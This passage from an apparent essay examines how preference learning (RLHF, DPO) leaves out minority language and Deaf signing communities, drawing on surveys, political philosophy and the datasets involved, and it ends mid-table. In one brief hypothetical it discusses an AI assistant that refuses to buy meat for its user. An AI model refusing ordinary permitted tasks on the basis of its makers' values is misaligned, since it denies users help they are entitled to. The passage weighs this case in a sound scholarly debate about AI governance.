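Other communities view spellcheckers differently. Blaschke and colleagues cite an earlier survey of about 1,300 speakers of Karelian, Breton, Basque and Sardinian, in which more people wanted spellcheckers than did not. In their own survey, Low German speakers, who already have several proposed spelling systems, were more favourable to spellcheckers than other respondents from Germany and Austria. A survey of 37 creole speakers found that speech tools were the most popular and spellcheckers were controversial. Whether speakers want a spellchecker seems to depend on whether they want a standard spelling, and 65 per cent of the dialect speakers did not.

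The creole survey also found that people fluent in the prestigious local language had less interest in creole tools. This makes it risky to extend the German results to Indigenous peoples. A Bavarian without dialect software can write Standard German, which is closely related and familiar to most dialect speakers. Blaschke and colleagues set aside four recent surveys of Indigenous communities because many Indigenous languages have no such relationship with the dominant language. In one of the four, Manuel Mager and colleagues interviewed community leaders, teachers and language activists about machine translation for Indigenous languages of the Americas, and concluded that community members need to take part in the research.

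Leaders and activists are easier to find than other speakers, but they may be keener on technology for their language. About a third of Blaschke and colleagues' respondents were active in preserving their dialect, and these people were more enthusiastic about many of the tools. Leaving them out of the analysis barely changed the order of preference. At least for German dialects, then, activists' answers are a fair guide to which tools speakers want most, but not to how many speakers want them.

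The survey's scale ran from "not useful" to "useful", so respondents could not use it to say that a tool would do harm. Someone who thought a spellchecker would damage the dialect gave the same answer as someone who would ignore it.

### Deaf people who would rather do without interpreters

Signers disagree even about interpreters, whom deaf organisations firmly defend. De Meulder quotes three deaf American authors, Hall, Brick and Millios, who write that deaf people would go without interpreters if they could. Deaf people give up some privacy when they use an interpreter, and they often have to brief the interpreter, keep watching them and sometimes calm their nerves. In one study De Meulder cites, deaf academics named working with interpreters as a main cause of impostor syndrome. A respondent to the survey by Atwell and colleagues complained that interpreters exploit deaf people's need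 for them by charging exorbitant fees. But another refused to rely on non-human technology for something as important and complex as interpreting.

Hall and colleagues say that deaf people would prefer to manage in the world on their own, but wanting to do without interpreters doesn't mean wanting AI. A doctor who signs would come closer to what they want than any app, because the patient could sign to the doctor directly. If researchers ask people to choose between an interpreter and a machine, they will miss those who want neither.

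Two deaf contributors to the British Deaf Association's discussions also took different views. One thought that AI might protect a client's confidentiality in new ways, while the other argued that human interpreters build trust, offer reassurance and adapt to a client's dialect and pace. *What are Deaf sign language users’ experiences as patients in healthcare services?*, a review of 51 papers, reports that patients worry about confidentiality because the Deaf community is small. Some therefore prefer a relative to interpret when the subject is sensitive, although relatives sometimes leave out part of what the doctor said.

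Nobody needs to resolve this disagreement for a single appointment. The patient knows what they want to keep private and from whom, so the hospital should accept their stated preference without asking for reasons.

Decisions about what to build or fund are harder because everyone has to live with the result. A majority in favour can hide the conditions that people attach. Reporting only the 21 yes answers in the global survey, for example, would leave out the 11 people who chose "Other". Developers also can't work out what people want from how they see deafness. Respondents who saw it only as a cultural identity said yes more often (77 per cent) than those who saw it as both an identity and a disability (62 per cent). Atwell and colleagues suggest that people who regard deafness as a disability are more open to the technology, and report that all respondents who saw it only as a disability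 supported developing it, but that group contained at most two people.

### Preferences that adapt to what is available

People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot have. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive because people adjust them to their options without noticing. The title comes from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village without a reliable supply of clean water, who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme came to raise their awareness. She concluded that we cannot judge what people are owed by how satisfied they are.

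Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) warns against treating people who have adapted their preferences to bad conditions as incapable of judging for themselves, since many are making a sensible choice among bad options. Khader argues that outsiders should suspect a preference when it harms the person's basic wellbeing and the person would probably give it up under better conditions. Even then, outsiders should talk to the person before trying to change anything.

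Video remote interpreting (VRI), in which a hospital patient sees an off-site interpreter on a tablet, is a good test because researchers have studied patients who have used it. In *Video Remote Interpreting Technology in Health Care*, Kushalnagar, Paludneviciene and Kushalnagar (2019) used American Sign Language to survey 555 deaf VRI users in the United States. Only 41 per cent were satisfied with the quality. Satisfaction was lower among people with a college degree (36 per cent) than among those with a high-school education (49 per cent), and lower among people with a regular doctor (36 per cent) than among those without one (47 per cent).

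Adaptation could explain this pattern, but the figures do not establish it. A patient who has rarely had a good conversation with a doctor may expect little and find a poor video link acceptable. But patients with a regular doctor may also have longer, more complicated appointments, in which a frozen screen does more damage. The difference by education was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other factors.

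Often a simpler explanation is that people compare a service with whatever else they could get. *Video Remote Sign Language Interpreting and Health Communication for Deaf Patients* (Rivas Velarde, Izquierdo Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 210 Deaf patients in Bogotá. One group had a routine check-up with an interpreter on a large screen. The other group used their usual methods, such as lip-reading, written notes or an interpreter they had arranged themselves. Patients with the video interpreter rated the consultation higher on four of 13 questions, including whether they had received all the necessary information and whether the doctor had involved them in decisions. The trial found no clear difference in how easy the doctor was to understand.

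The trial did not compare video with an in-person interpreter provided by the hospital. Rivas Velarde, Jagoe and Cuculick (2022), in *Video Relay Interpretation and Overcoming Barriers in Health Care for Deaf Users*, reviewed 15 studies, all from high-income countries, and found that users tend to prefer in-person interpreters. One of those studies also found that many patients prefer video to notes or lip-reading. These preferences are compatible. Reporting that a patient "prefers video" means little without naming the alternative, and in some places there is no alternative. *Combating Medical Violence Against Deaf, DeafBlind, Blind and Partially Sighted Communities* cites a study in Ontario in which hospitals refused to book interpreters because of the cost and left patients to pay.

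People's adaptation to poor options explains their contentment better than their complaints. Connecticut Public's *Deaf patients in Connecticut struggle to access interpreter services* (2024) reports that 93 per cent of participants in a survey of the state's deaf, deafblind and hard-of-hearing community wanted hospitals to use video remote interpreting (VRI) only as a last resort or not at all. The article doesn't give the number of participants. But many hospitals rely on VRI, and people who reject what a hospital routinely offers them have not resigned themselves to it, so there is no reason to discount their views as adaptive.

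The concept is also easy to abuse. A hearing person who regards deafness as a misfortune could dismiss a Deaf person's pleasure in signing as sour grapes, and nothing the Deaf person said would count against this. People's own second thoughts are better evidence. Many respondents to the survey by Atwell and colleagues, especially hard-of-hearing people, regretted not learning to sign earlier. Some hard-of-hearing respondents also said that captions met many of their needs. They may be satisfied with captions partly because nobody taught them to sign, but finding out would require talking with them.

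Developers can accept some adapted preferences without correcting for them. A few of the German dialect speakers saw little use for a search engine in dialect because they find Standard German easier to write. This preference may reflect their upbringing, but it does them no obvious harm.

### When one patient's choice limits another's

Video remote interpreting (VRI) may be a good choice for a patient having a quick check-up. One respondent to the survey by Atwell and colleagues said that it saves time, since requesting an in-person interpreter can delay the appointment. It also saves the hospital money. According to Kushalnagar and colleagues, a doctor pays for two hours of an in-person interpreter even if the appointment lasts 20 minutes, whereas a video interpreter charges only for the minutes used. Once a hospital has the equipment, it has a reason to offer video to everyone, including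 patients for whom it works badly.

US federal regulations recognise video remote interpreting (VRI) as one possible way to provide effective communication. The National Association of the Deaf's *Minimum Standards for Video Remote Interpreting Services in Medical Settings*, written with Deaf Seniors of America, describes how hospitals took this as permission to offer nothing else. Some insisted that they had no duty to bring in an interpreter at all. A deaf lawyer quoted by Hearing Review also said that hospitals had become less willing to bring in interpreters since they acquired VRI. Neither source measures how many interpreter bookings patients lost, but the association receives many complaints and is well placed to notice the pattern.

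Kim Silva, a deaf woman in Connecticut, asked Hartford Hospital for an interpreter for an operation in November 2023, but the hospital gave her a tablet for video interpreting. She was face down in restraints on the operating table and couldn't see the screen before the anaesthetic took effect. "I thought I was gonna die," she told Connecticut Public. Her case shows what can happen when video is the only option. No interpreter was available that day and the state has a shortage, so the case does not show that other patients' acceptance of video was the cause.

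De Meulder's example of "slippery slope rights" is video interpreting in hospitals. Slippery slope arguments are weak when nothing pushes events from one step to the next. Here, the lower cost gave hospitals a motive to extend the use of video interpreting, and they treated the regulations as permission. Sign language AI could give them a stronger motive, since software may cost less than any interpreter. Hospitals would still need a law or policy that counts AI as sufficient, and deaf organisations have good reason to oppose one.

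These organisations face what De Meulder calls a double bind. They know that interpreting has faults and that some members would welcome an alternative, but if they say so, a government may cut the service that other members depend on. More members may therefore be willing to use an AI tool than an organisation's public caution suggests. An anonymous survey may better reflect what individuals want for themselves, but it doesn't show how losing interpreting services would affect everyone else.

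The National Association of the Deaf proposes rules that let patients choose video interpreting without making it the default. A hospital may use video while an in-person interpreter is on the way, and for an unscheduled visit the interpreter should arrive within two hours. It may also use video for patients who have not asked for an in-person interpreter, but staff may not discourage anyone from asking for one. Under such rules, a patient's preference for video should be taken at face value because it affects only that patient's appointment.

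The rules work only if interpreters are available. In its *Position Paper on the right of deaf people* to choose International Sign interpreting, which serves signers from different countries, the World Federation of the Deaf notes that there are too few qualified interpreters, especially in the Global South. It therefore asks governments and event organisers both to recognise the right to choose and to pay for the interpreters.

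## What an annotator's judgment counts for

The simplest way to bring an absent community into preference learning is to hire some of its members as annotators. A company building an ASL translator could pay ten Deaf signers to compare pairs of translations and mark the better one. Whether this restores anything the community had lost depends on how the company treats their answers. Coyne, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three roles for annotators, who may extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence, or hold authority. Developers rarely say which role they intend, but it affects whom they should hire, how they should handle disagreements among annotators, and whether a community has grounds for complaint if nobody asked it.

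### Extending the designers' judgment

On the extension account, annotators answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every output. OpenAI's researchers described their work this way in 2022, when they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and agreeing with them less than 75 per cent of the time counted against applicants for annotation work.

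Designers who want annotators to apply the designers' own judgment should recruit people who think as they do. The designers can treat disagreement as error and overrule any answer they dislike. On this account, they don't owe an absent community a say. Coyne considers worries about diversity misplaced here, and would even expect the annotators to resemble the designers.

This doesn't show that designers are entitled to use the extension account for every question. Coyne thinks it suits matters of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because the product belongs to the company and affects its reputation. That argument is weaker for a signing avatar because the company doesn't own the language, even though it may see the choice between signing like a television interpreter and signing like Deaf people among themselves as a matter of house style.

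### Supplying evidence

On the evidence account, annotators know something that the designers do not, which may be a fact such as whether an ASL sentence means "I missed the train". The company should then recruit people who know ASL well, and if they disagree, somebody is probably wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem supports taking the majority answer. If each person is more likely than not to be right, and they make mistakes independently, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, warn that real voters almost never meet these conditions. Annotators who all learned ASL on the same interpreting course, for example, would tend to make the same mistakes, so hiring more of them would help little.

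Annotators can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether signers find a particular sign offensive. The company then needs a sample that resembles the community, or somebody who knows its views unusually well. Disagreement is part of this evidence. If 60 per cent of signers object to a sign, a majority vote records only that the sign is offensive, so Coyne recommends keeping the percentage.

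When a community is absent, the designers lose its testimony. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know, and that outsiders often cannot foresee how a decision will harm others. Kim Silva, the patient who could not see her video interpreter, knows of a failure that an engineer might never think of. To find such failures, a company needs a wide range of annotators rather than a group proportional to the population, because a single deafblind signer may report a problem that a hundred sighted signers would miss.

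### Holding authority

On the authority account, annotators' answers bind the designers because of who the annotators are, whether or not they know more. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and requires that the annotators be a random or representative selection of the population and that the designers have agreed to be bound. A single annotator has no authority, however expert. If the community is absent, the product may still work well, but it lacks legitimacy for that community because the people who shaped it had no right to decide for the others.

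Disagreement among representatives is normal, so the company should not remove dissenters or use agreement as a measure of quality. It needs a fair rule for deciding. Majority rule is the usual choice. Part of its appeal is that people who lose one vote may win the next, but speakers of a small language on a general panel could lose every vote about their language.

A panel of 1,000 US residents drawn at random would probably include no Cherokee speakers. About 2,000 people speak Cherokee, so only about one in 170 such panels would include one. Coyne notes that some people think minorities should have influence even when their numbers are too small to earn them a place. This seems essential for language technology, because random selection from the whole country would leave out the people with most at stake.

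A company can treat annotators' judgments as both evidence and authority. Courts treat verdicts this way, accepting them both because juries tend to be right and because of how the court chose the jurors. A company cannot combine authority with extension, because nobody can represent the public while answering as the company would. Coyne advises separating the questions and deciding the annotators' role for each one.

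### The hearing signer who makes no mistakes

Suppose a company hires a hearing woman who grew up with Deaf parents and signs fluently. She labels every sentence correctly, and no Deaf person works on the project.

A Deaf signer's labels would be no more accurate than the annotator's. But the company still has to verify the annotator's labels, and it can do so only by comparing them with how Deaf people sign, so it relies on the Deaf community even if it never hires a Deaf person.

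It is harder for an annotator to judge whether a sign is offensive. Suppose the company's avatar uses an old sign for a nationality that imitates a facial feature. The annotator says that many signers now avoid it, and she may well be right. But the company needs to know how many signers object and which ones, and she can give only her impression. Asking a broad group of Deaf signers would be better, but asking three Deaf friends from the same university might be worse, since she may know a wider range of signers than they do. The company should judge her as it would any other source of evidence.

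The last question is whether the company should sell a translator to hospitals at all. Suppose the annotator correctly predicts that 70 per cent of Deaf signers would say no. The company would know their view but could still go ahead. Her prediction, like an opinion poll, gives Deaf signers no vote in the decision, and knowing their views does not entitle her to decide for them.

Deaf adults can speak for themselves, so they do not need the annotator as a guardian, even if she would be a perfect one. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) reserves guardianship for people who cannot act for themselves, such as young children, or who cannot judge their own interests. He also argues that a guardian needs to know what is in those people's interests and be willing to act on it even when the guardian's own interests differ. The annotator has the knowledge, but her willingness is less certain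 if she also works as an interpreter, since the translator might take some of her work.

Replacing her with one Deaf annotator would not solve the problem either, because a lone annotator has no authority. The task is also too narrow. However many preference pairs Deaf signers label, the task gives them no way to answer that the product should not exist. Steingrüber and Baum argue that RLHF in general is a technique for putting standards into a system, and that either experts or the public could have chosen those standards, so using human feedback does not by itself make the choice democratic.

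### Why being affected might entitle people to a say

The case for giving signers authority rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the intuition that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are subject to forces they can hardly control. A version of the principle appears in Roman law, and the political scientist Robert Dahl applied it to governments in 1970. Many later writers extend it to companies, according to Fung and Gray in *The All-Affected Principle*. Fung and Gray add that a say can mean a vote, a right to speak before a decision, or a duty on the decision-maker to consider the effects on others.

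If the principle covers companies, the argument for authority is that signers should have a say in decisions about sign language technology because those decisions affect them. This includes the choices annotators make between outputs and the company's earlier decisions about what to build.

The best-known modern defence of the all-affected principle is Goodin's *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). Goodin points out that the principle is circular if it covers only the people whom a decision actually affects. Thousands of patients will deal with a company's hospital translator if the company goes ahead with it, but none will if it drops the plan. So nobody can list the affected people until the company has decided, yet that list was supposed to settle who takes part in the decision. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect.

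This brings in far too many people. Goodin accepts that, in principle, almost everyone in the world should have a vote on almost everything. A hearing taxpayer who helps pay for interpreters would have a say on the hospital translator, and so would the company's shareholders. Goodin argues that including people with no real interest in the matter does no harm because they will vote at random and not change the result, but concedes that non-random votes from such people would be a cause for concern. People who are barely affected can still have firm opinions, as did the educators who voted in 1880 to ban sign languages from schools.

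A narrower principle works better. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. For a company, those decisions include whose signing to record, which languages to support and when to release the product. The principle also covers the foreseeable risk that hospitals will replace interpreters with the product, but not every remote effect on the economy. Goodin later suggested, in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), that people's right to vote together should depend on how often, deeply, broadly and certainly they interact. By that test, a Deaf person who would encounter the translator at the clinic, the bank and the station has a much stronger claim than the taxpayer.

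### Unequal stakes and optional products

Even among affected people, an equal say can be unfair. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters greatly to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail and everyone loses what they cared about most. If the votes of those with more at stake count for more, all three pass.

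Angell and Huseby therefore want people to have more say in a decision the more it affects them. They reject a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who would give everyone the same total voting power and let them divide it among the decisions that affect them. The two schemes would probably have similar results for sign language technology, because signers would have more weight under the first and, under the second, could use more of their voting power on these decisions than most hearing people would.

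Angell and Huseby deny that investing more money always means having a stronger interest, so on their view a company can't claim the largest stake merely because it has invested the most. A few poor people who may lose a place central to their traditional way of life can have more at stake than a billionaire who has invested in it. Losing control of a language seems comparable. But somebody has to measure the stakes, and it should not be the company.

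The company could also say that nobody has to use its product. Steingrüber and Baum take this seriously. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user, its makers have not coerced the user as long as another assistant or an ordinary shop will do, but they would have if everybody had to shop through that assistant. One remedy is therefore to ensure that people can choose among several systems with different values.

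That remedy works better for English than for a language with 50,000 speakers, which may have only one usable system. It also fails a Deaf patient whose hospital offers only the translator. Signers have a stronger claim to decide about a system that public services force them to use than about an optional phone app. But the same product can become harder to avoid, as video interpreting did in some hospitals, so a company can't settle the matter by pointing out that the app was optional at launch.

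### Annotators hold no office

Even if signers should have a say, a company's annotators cannot necessarily exercise it for them. The company selects the annotators, pays them, writes their questions and can end their contracts. The main problem is that the annotators owe their positions to the company they would be supposed to restrain, whereas legislators do not owe their seats to the organisation that the legislature restrains. Pay matters less, since legislators and judges are also paid.

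Coyne replies that institutions can create bodies that have authority over them, as governments do when they set up independent agencies. A company could choose its values and its counting rule, then let the annotators decide. This is possible in principle, but the law usually protects an independent agency, and a government that ignores the agency may be taken to court. Annotators have no such protection unless the company gives it to them. The company could publish how it chose them and commit in advance to accepting answers it dislikes. Coyne acknowledges that companies seldom give explicit consent of this kind.

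A company that claims to have let Deaf annotators decide, but removes those who disagree with it, is worse than one that openly follows its own preferences. The first company keeps control but appears to pass some of the responsibility to people it could overrule. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

Independence would not settle who belongs on the panel. Steingrüber and Baum point out that every democratic procedure starts from rules that some of the people involved may reasonably reject. For a panel of signers, somebody has to decide whether hearing children of Deaf parents may join and whether people who learned to sign at 30 count equally. If the panel decides, somebody must already have chosen the panel. Real democracies face the same problem and still function, so it does not justify leaving the choice to the company, but it is a reason to involve the community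 in setting the rules.

### Answers that are not preferences

All this assumes that annotators' answers express what they think. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the answers often do not. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers are called non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, so changing the wording can change the preference. An adaptive preference differs from both because it may be stable and sincere, even though bad options shaped it.

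Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings by the same annotator in existing data. One annotator saw an exchange in which a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help three separate times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls 100 for harmfulness, but gave a reworded version 0. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 71 per cent of ratings stayed within 15 points of each other, while about 17 per cent differed by more than 30.

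Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result uses the dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of 150 English prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and recorded the majority's verdict. They report that removing inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. But in their appendix, keeping only the more consistent half of annotators changed just 17 verdicts, or 11 per cent. Keeping only the less consistent half changed another 11 verdicts, and the 18.6 per cent figure appears to add the two together.

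Even 11 per cent would matter, but two features of the study probably inflate it. First, Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts, where a few votes can change the verdict. Second, Ghafouri and colleagues counted annotators as inconsistent if their ratings varied widely among prompts on the same theme, such as harm to children, even though those prompts differed in severity. A careful annotator who rated mild prompts low and severe ones high could look inconsistent, while someone who rated everything on the theme as very harmful would look reliable. This may be partly why the "consistent" half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. The repeated greeting is better evidence than the 18.6 per cent figure that some answers don't reflect preferences.

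### When the whole panel is five people

A company with thousands of English-speaking annotators can discard the unreliable ones and hire more. With a small language, discarding annotators can lose as much accuracy as it gains. Suppose 70 per cent of a community find an output offensive and a company asks five members chosen at random. If all five answer sincerely, their majority will match the community's 84 per cent of the time. If on average one answer in five is no better than a coin toss, the figure falls to 78 per cent. Dropping two people and keeping three who always answer sincerely also gives 78 per cent.

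In any case, the company could not easily tell which annotators to drop. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits did little to predict who would be inconsistent. They recommend checking each annotator's consistency by showing at least 15 to 20 items twice, with the repeats making up 5 to 8 per cent of that person's work. Each annotator would therefore have to judge roughly 200 to 400 items. That is routine for a professional annotator but a lot to ask of an elderly speaker who is one of the last to know a language well.

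Repeating items also fails to identify annotators who interpret the question differently but answer consistently. One signer might take "natural signing" to mean the way Deaf friends sign, and another the way interpreters sign on television. Both would pass every consistency test, and the company would average answers to two different questions. The risk is greater when the instructions are in written English, which may be an annotator's second language. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria. In a small community that could be the whole panel, so interviews are more practical there than with a large company's workforce. The company should also let annotators say that they cannot judge an item, and ask them to explain their choices.

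If a company asked annotators for evidence, it can give an unstable answer less weight, as a court would with a witness who keeps changing their story. It cannot do this if it promised the annotators authority. Voters keep their votes when they change their minds, and a representative who has not yet formed a view needs more information and time to discuss the question with others.

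## What preference learning does with a group that supplies no judgments

A company can decide how much weight to give five signers' answers only if it has collected them. Often nobody from a small language community marks any preference pairs, so the community is absent from preference learning even if its members wrote some of the pretraining text. The finished model will still suit them well or badly, and the formulas behind RLHF and DPO show why the company cannot learn which from the training data.

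### From preference pairs to scores

Both methods usually start from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, and that the larger the gap between two scores, the more often people prefer the higher-scoring output. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, write it like this:

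$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator who sees the prompt $x$ prefers the output $y_w$ (the winner) to $y_l$ (the loser). The score, or reward, of an output $y$ is $r(x,y)$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is about 2.718, turns any number into a probability. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 0.85 gives the higher-scoring output a 70 per cent chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent.

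In RLHF, developers train the reward model to give the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. DPO uses the language model's own probabilities in place of the scores, and the training algorithm minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

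Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, answers $x$ with $y$. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. $D$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. $\beta$, often 0.1, controls how close the model must stay to the frozen copy.

Each term of the form $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as a score, which is positive if training has made an output more likely and negative if less likely. At the start the two copies are identical, so every score is zero and each pair contributes a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the winners' scores rise above the losers'.

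Neither formula has a term for the person who marked the pair.

### A share of zero

Annotators often come from groups that want different things. *MiCRo* (2025) therefore treats preference data as a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, one for each group. In a simplified version, the probability that an annotator picked at random prefers output A to output B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{g} w_g \,\sigma\big(r_g(x,A) - r_g(x,B)\big)$$

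where $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of the annotators and $r_g$ is the score that this group would give. The shares add up to 1.

If a group supplies no annotators, its share is zero and its term vanishes, whatever its scores are. The company would expect the same data whether the group's members love output A, hate it or don't care, so the data are consistent with any preferences the group might have. Collecting a million more pairs from everyone else would make the estimates of the other groups' scores more precise but add no information about this group's.

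Pollsters who reach too few young people correct for it by giving each young person's answer more weight. The weight is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Applied to annotators, this method gives a group with 0.5 per cent of users and 0.1 per cent of annotators a weight of 5. It fails for a group with no annotators, because the formula divides by zero and there are no answers to weight. With a single annotator the calculation works, but that person's opinions then stand for the whole group's.

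Developers can still make an assumption about the missing scores, for example that signers want the same things as other users. That assumption may be correct, but the preference data can't test it, because the data would be the same if it were false.

Members of the group also need to be identifiable among the annotators. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably rank outputs by their average reward across users if there are at least two types of user and the data do not record who made each judgment. A single comparison shows which output somebody preferred but not how much it mattered to them. The very strong preferences of a few people can therefore go undetected among the choices of many who hardly care and choose almost at random.

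### When half a per cent of users disagree

Suppose a community makes up 0.5 per cent of a chatbot's users. Only 20 per cent of the community would choose reply A over reply B, compared with 70 per cent of other users. The company recruits its annotators only from the other users and estimates that 70 per cent of all users prefer A. The true figure is 69.75 per cent (0.995 × 70 + 0.005 × 20).

This estimate is off by a quarter of a percentage point for the whole population, which no ordinary evaluation would detect, but by 50 points for the community. In Bradley–Terry terms, the reward model learns to score A about 0.85 higher than B, while the community's own scores would put B about 1.39 higher than A. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give the reply that four in five community members like less.

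Asking even five members, chosen at random, would help a great deal. About three times in four, at most one of them would choose A, which would happen only 3 per cent of the time if the community felt as other users do. Such a result would give the company good reason to look further. A sample of five is too small to tell 20 per cent from 35, because its standard error (the typical distance between a sample's result and the truth) is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 5, or about 18 points. With 50 members, the standard error falls to about 6 points, which is precise enough to establish that most of the community prefers B.

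The company would have to seek out members of the community, because a random sample of its users would need about 1,000 people to include five members and about 10,000 to include 50. The company would also have to keep the members' answers separate. If it pools five members' answers with those of 995 other users, the population estimate becomes correct, at about 69.75 per cent, but a single reward model trained on the pool still favours A.

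The same thing can happen with models that are meant to adapt to each user. *PAFO* (2026) finds that a personalised reward model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences. Its remedy is to continue training on data from the minority, which requires having that data and labels that identify whose it is.

### Which languages have preference data

Most companies keep their preference data private, but some datasets are public. One of the earliest, HH, is entirely in English and comes from 115 annotators. For PRISM, a later dataset, researchers recruited 1,500 people, but only 1 per cent of their comparisons are in languages other than English. Two recent datasets were meant to improve on these. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the chipmaker Nvidia. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues,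 2026) describes one from Meta called Community Alignment.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 169,352 | 115 | English |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 99% English |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | over 6,400 | English and 13 others |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi |

Together, the two newer datasets cover 15 languages. Each is an official language of at least one country, and none is a sign language. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference has 8,063 comparisons, of which 30 per cent are in Chinese. Indonesian has the fewest, about 2 per cent or roughly 170 comparisons, although more than 200 million people speak it.

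Wang and colleagues chose their languages in proportion to how often they appeared in conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered up to April 2023. People had little reason to talk to ChatGPT in a language it handled badly, so the languages that early chatbots served worst also got the least preference data for improving later ones. Annotators had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, which excludes speakers who do not write English. The team also dropped comparisons on which annotators strongly disagreed, taking this as a sign that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. Dropping them makes the data cleaner but removes the questions that divide a language community.

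Community Alignment includes groups of annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each of its five countries. This balancing does little for minority languages within those countries, because a Breton speaker in the French group would still have compared answers in French.

Another source is arena votes, which come from websites where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer, so the languages depend on who visits. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) used arena votes in *MR3* to help train a reward model on 72 languages, more than any earlier one. But of the six sources they list, only the arena votes and HelpSteer3-Preference record human preferences between answers. The others are general knowledge, coding and maths questions, and a safety dataset. A language can therefore be one of the 72 even if none of its speakers has compared two answers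 in it.

### When neither answer is what the annotator wants

Recruiting members of a community helps only if the outputs they compare differ in ways they care about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, no annotator can express a preference for a religious one.

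Researchers showed everyday requests to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and asked them to choose among replies prepared to reflect different values. They also gave the requests to 21 language models. People's preferences varied widely within every country, while the models' replies were much alike and, in English, matched only 41 per cent of the human preferences. When a model wrote four replies independently, in 60 to 80 per cent of cases none of the four leaned towards traditional values or towards economic and physical security.

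Researchers tried to train models towards particular values using the requests in PRISM. When they used PRISM's original candidate replies, which came from 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the versions without this training about as often as chance. When a single model wrote four deliberately different replies to each request, the fine-tuned models won 70 to 90 per cent of the time. A judge model chose the preferred replies, so the results show which preferences training can pick up but are not evidence of which preferences people hold.

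The same problem could easily arise with a minority language. Most German dialect speakers surveyed by Blaschke and colleagues did not want a standard spelling. If a company asked them to compare two replies in the same standardised spelling, they would pick one, and the company would have no record that they disliked both.

### Borrowing preferences from English

Developers who have no judgments from a language community usually use English ones instead. They can translate English preference pairs, or use a reward model trained on English pairs to score outputs in other languages.

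In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) machine-translated an English test of reward models into 23 languages and had people check the translations. Each item has a prompt and two answers, and the translations keep the English labels for which answer is better. Every model did worse than in English. Language models that acted as judges lost about 3 per cent on average, while conventional reward models and models trained with DPO lost more than 8 per cent. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, chose the answer labelled better 83.5 per cent of the time. Later models do better, and the largest version of mR3, the reward model trained on 72 languages, reaches 89 per cent.

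These 23 languages are mostly large ones. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) covers four Indian languages with less data, again using translated English pairs. For a prompt about how to hotwire a car, a reward model scored the safe answer above the unsafe one in English and Hindi, but below it in Bodo. Across three datasets, two small open reward models were often little more accurate than a coin toss.

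| Language | Accuracy as released | Accuracy with RELIC |
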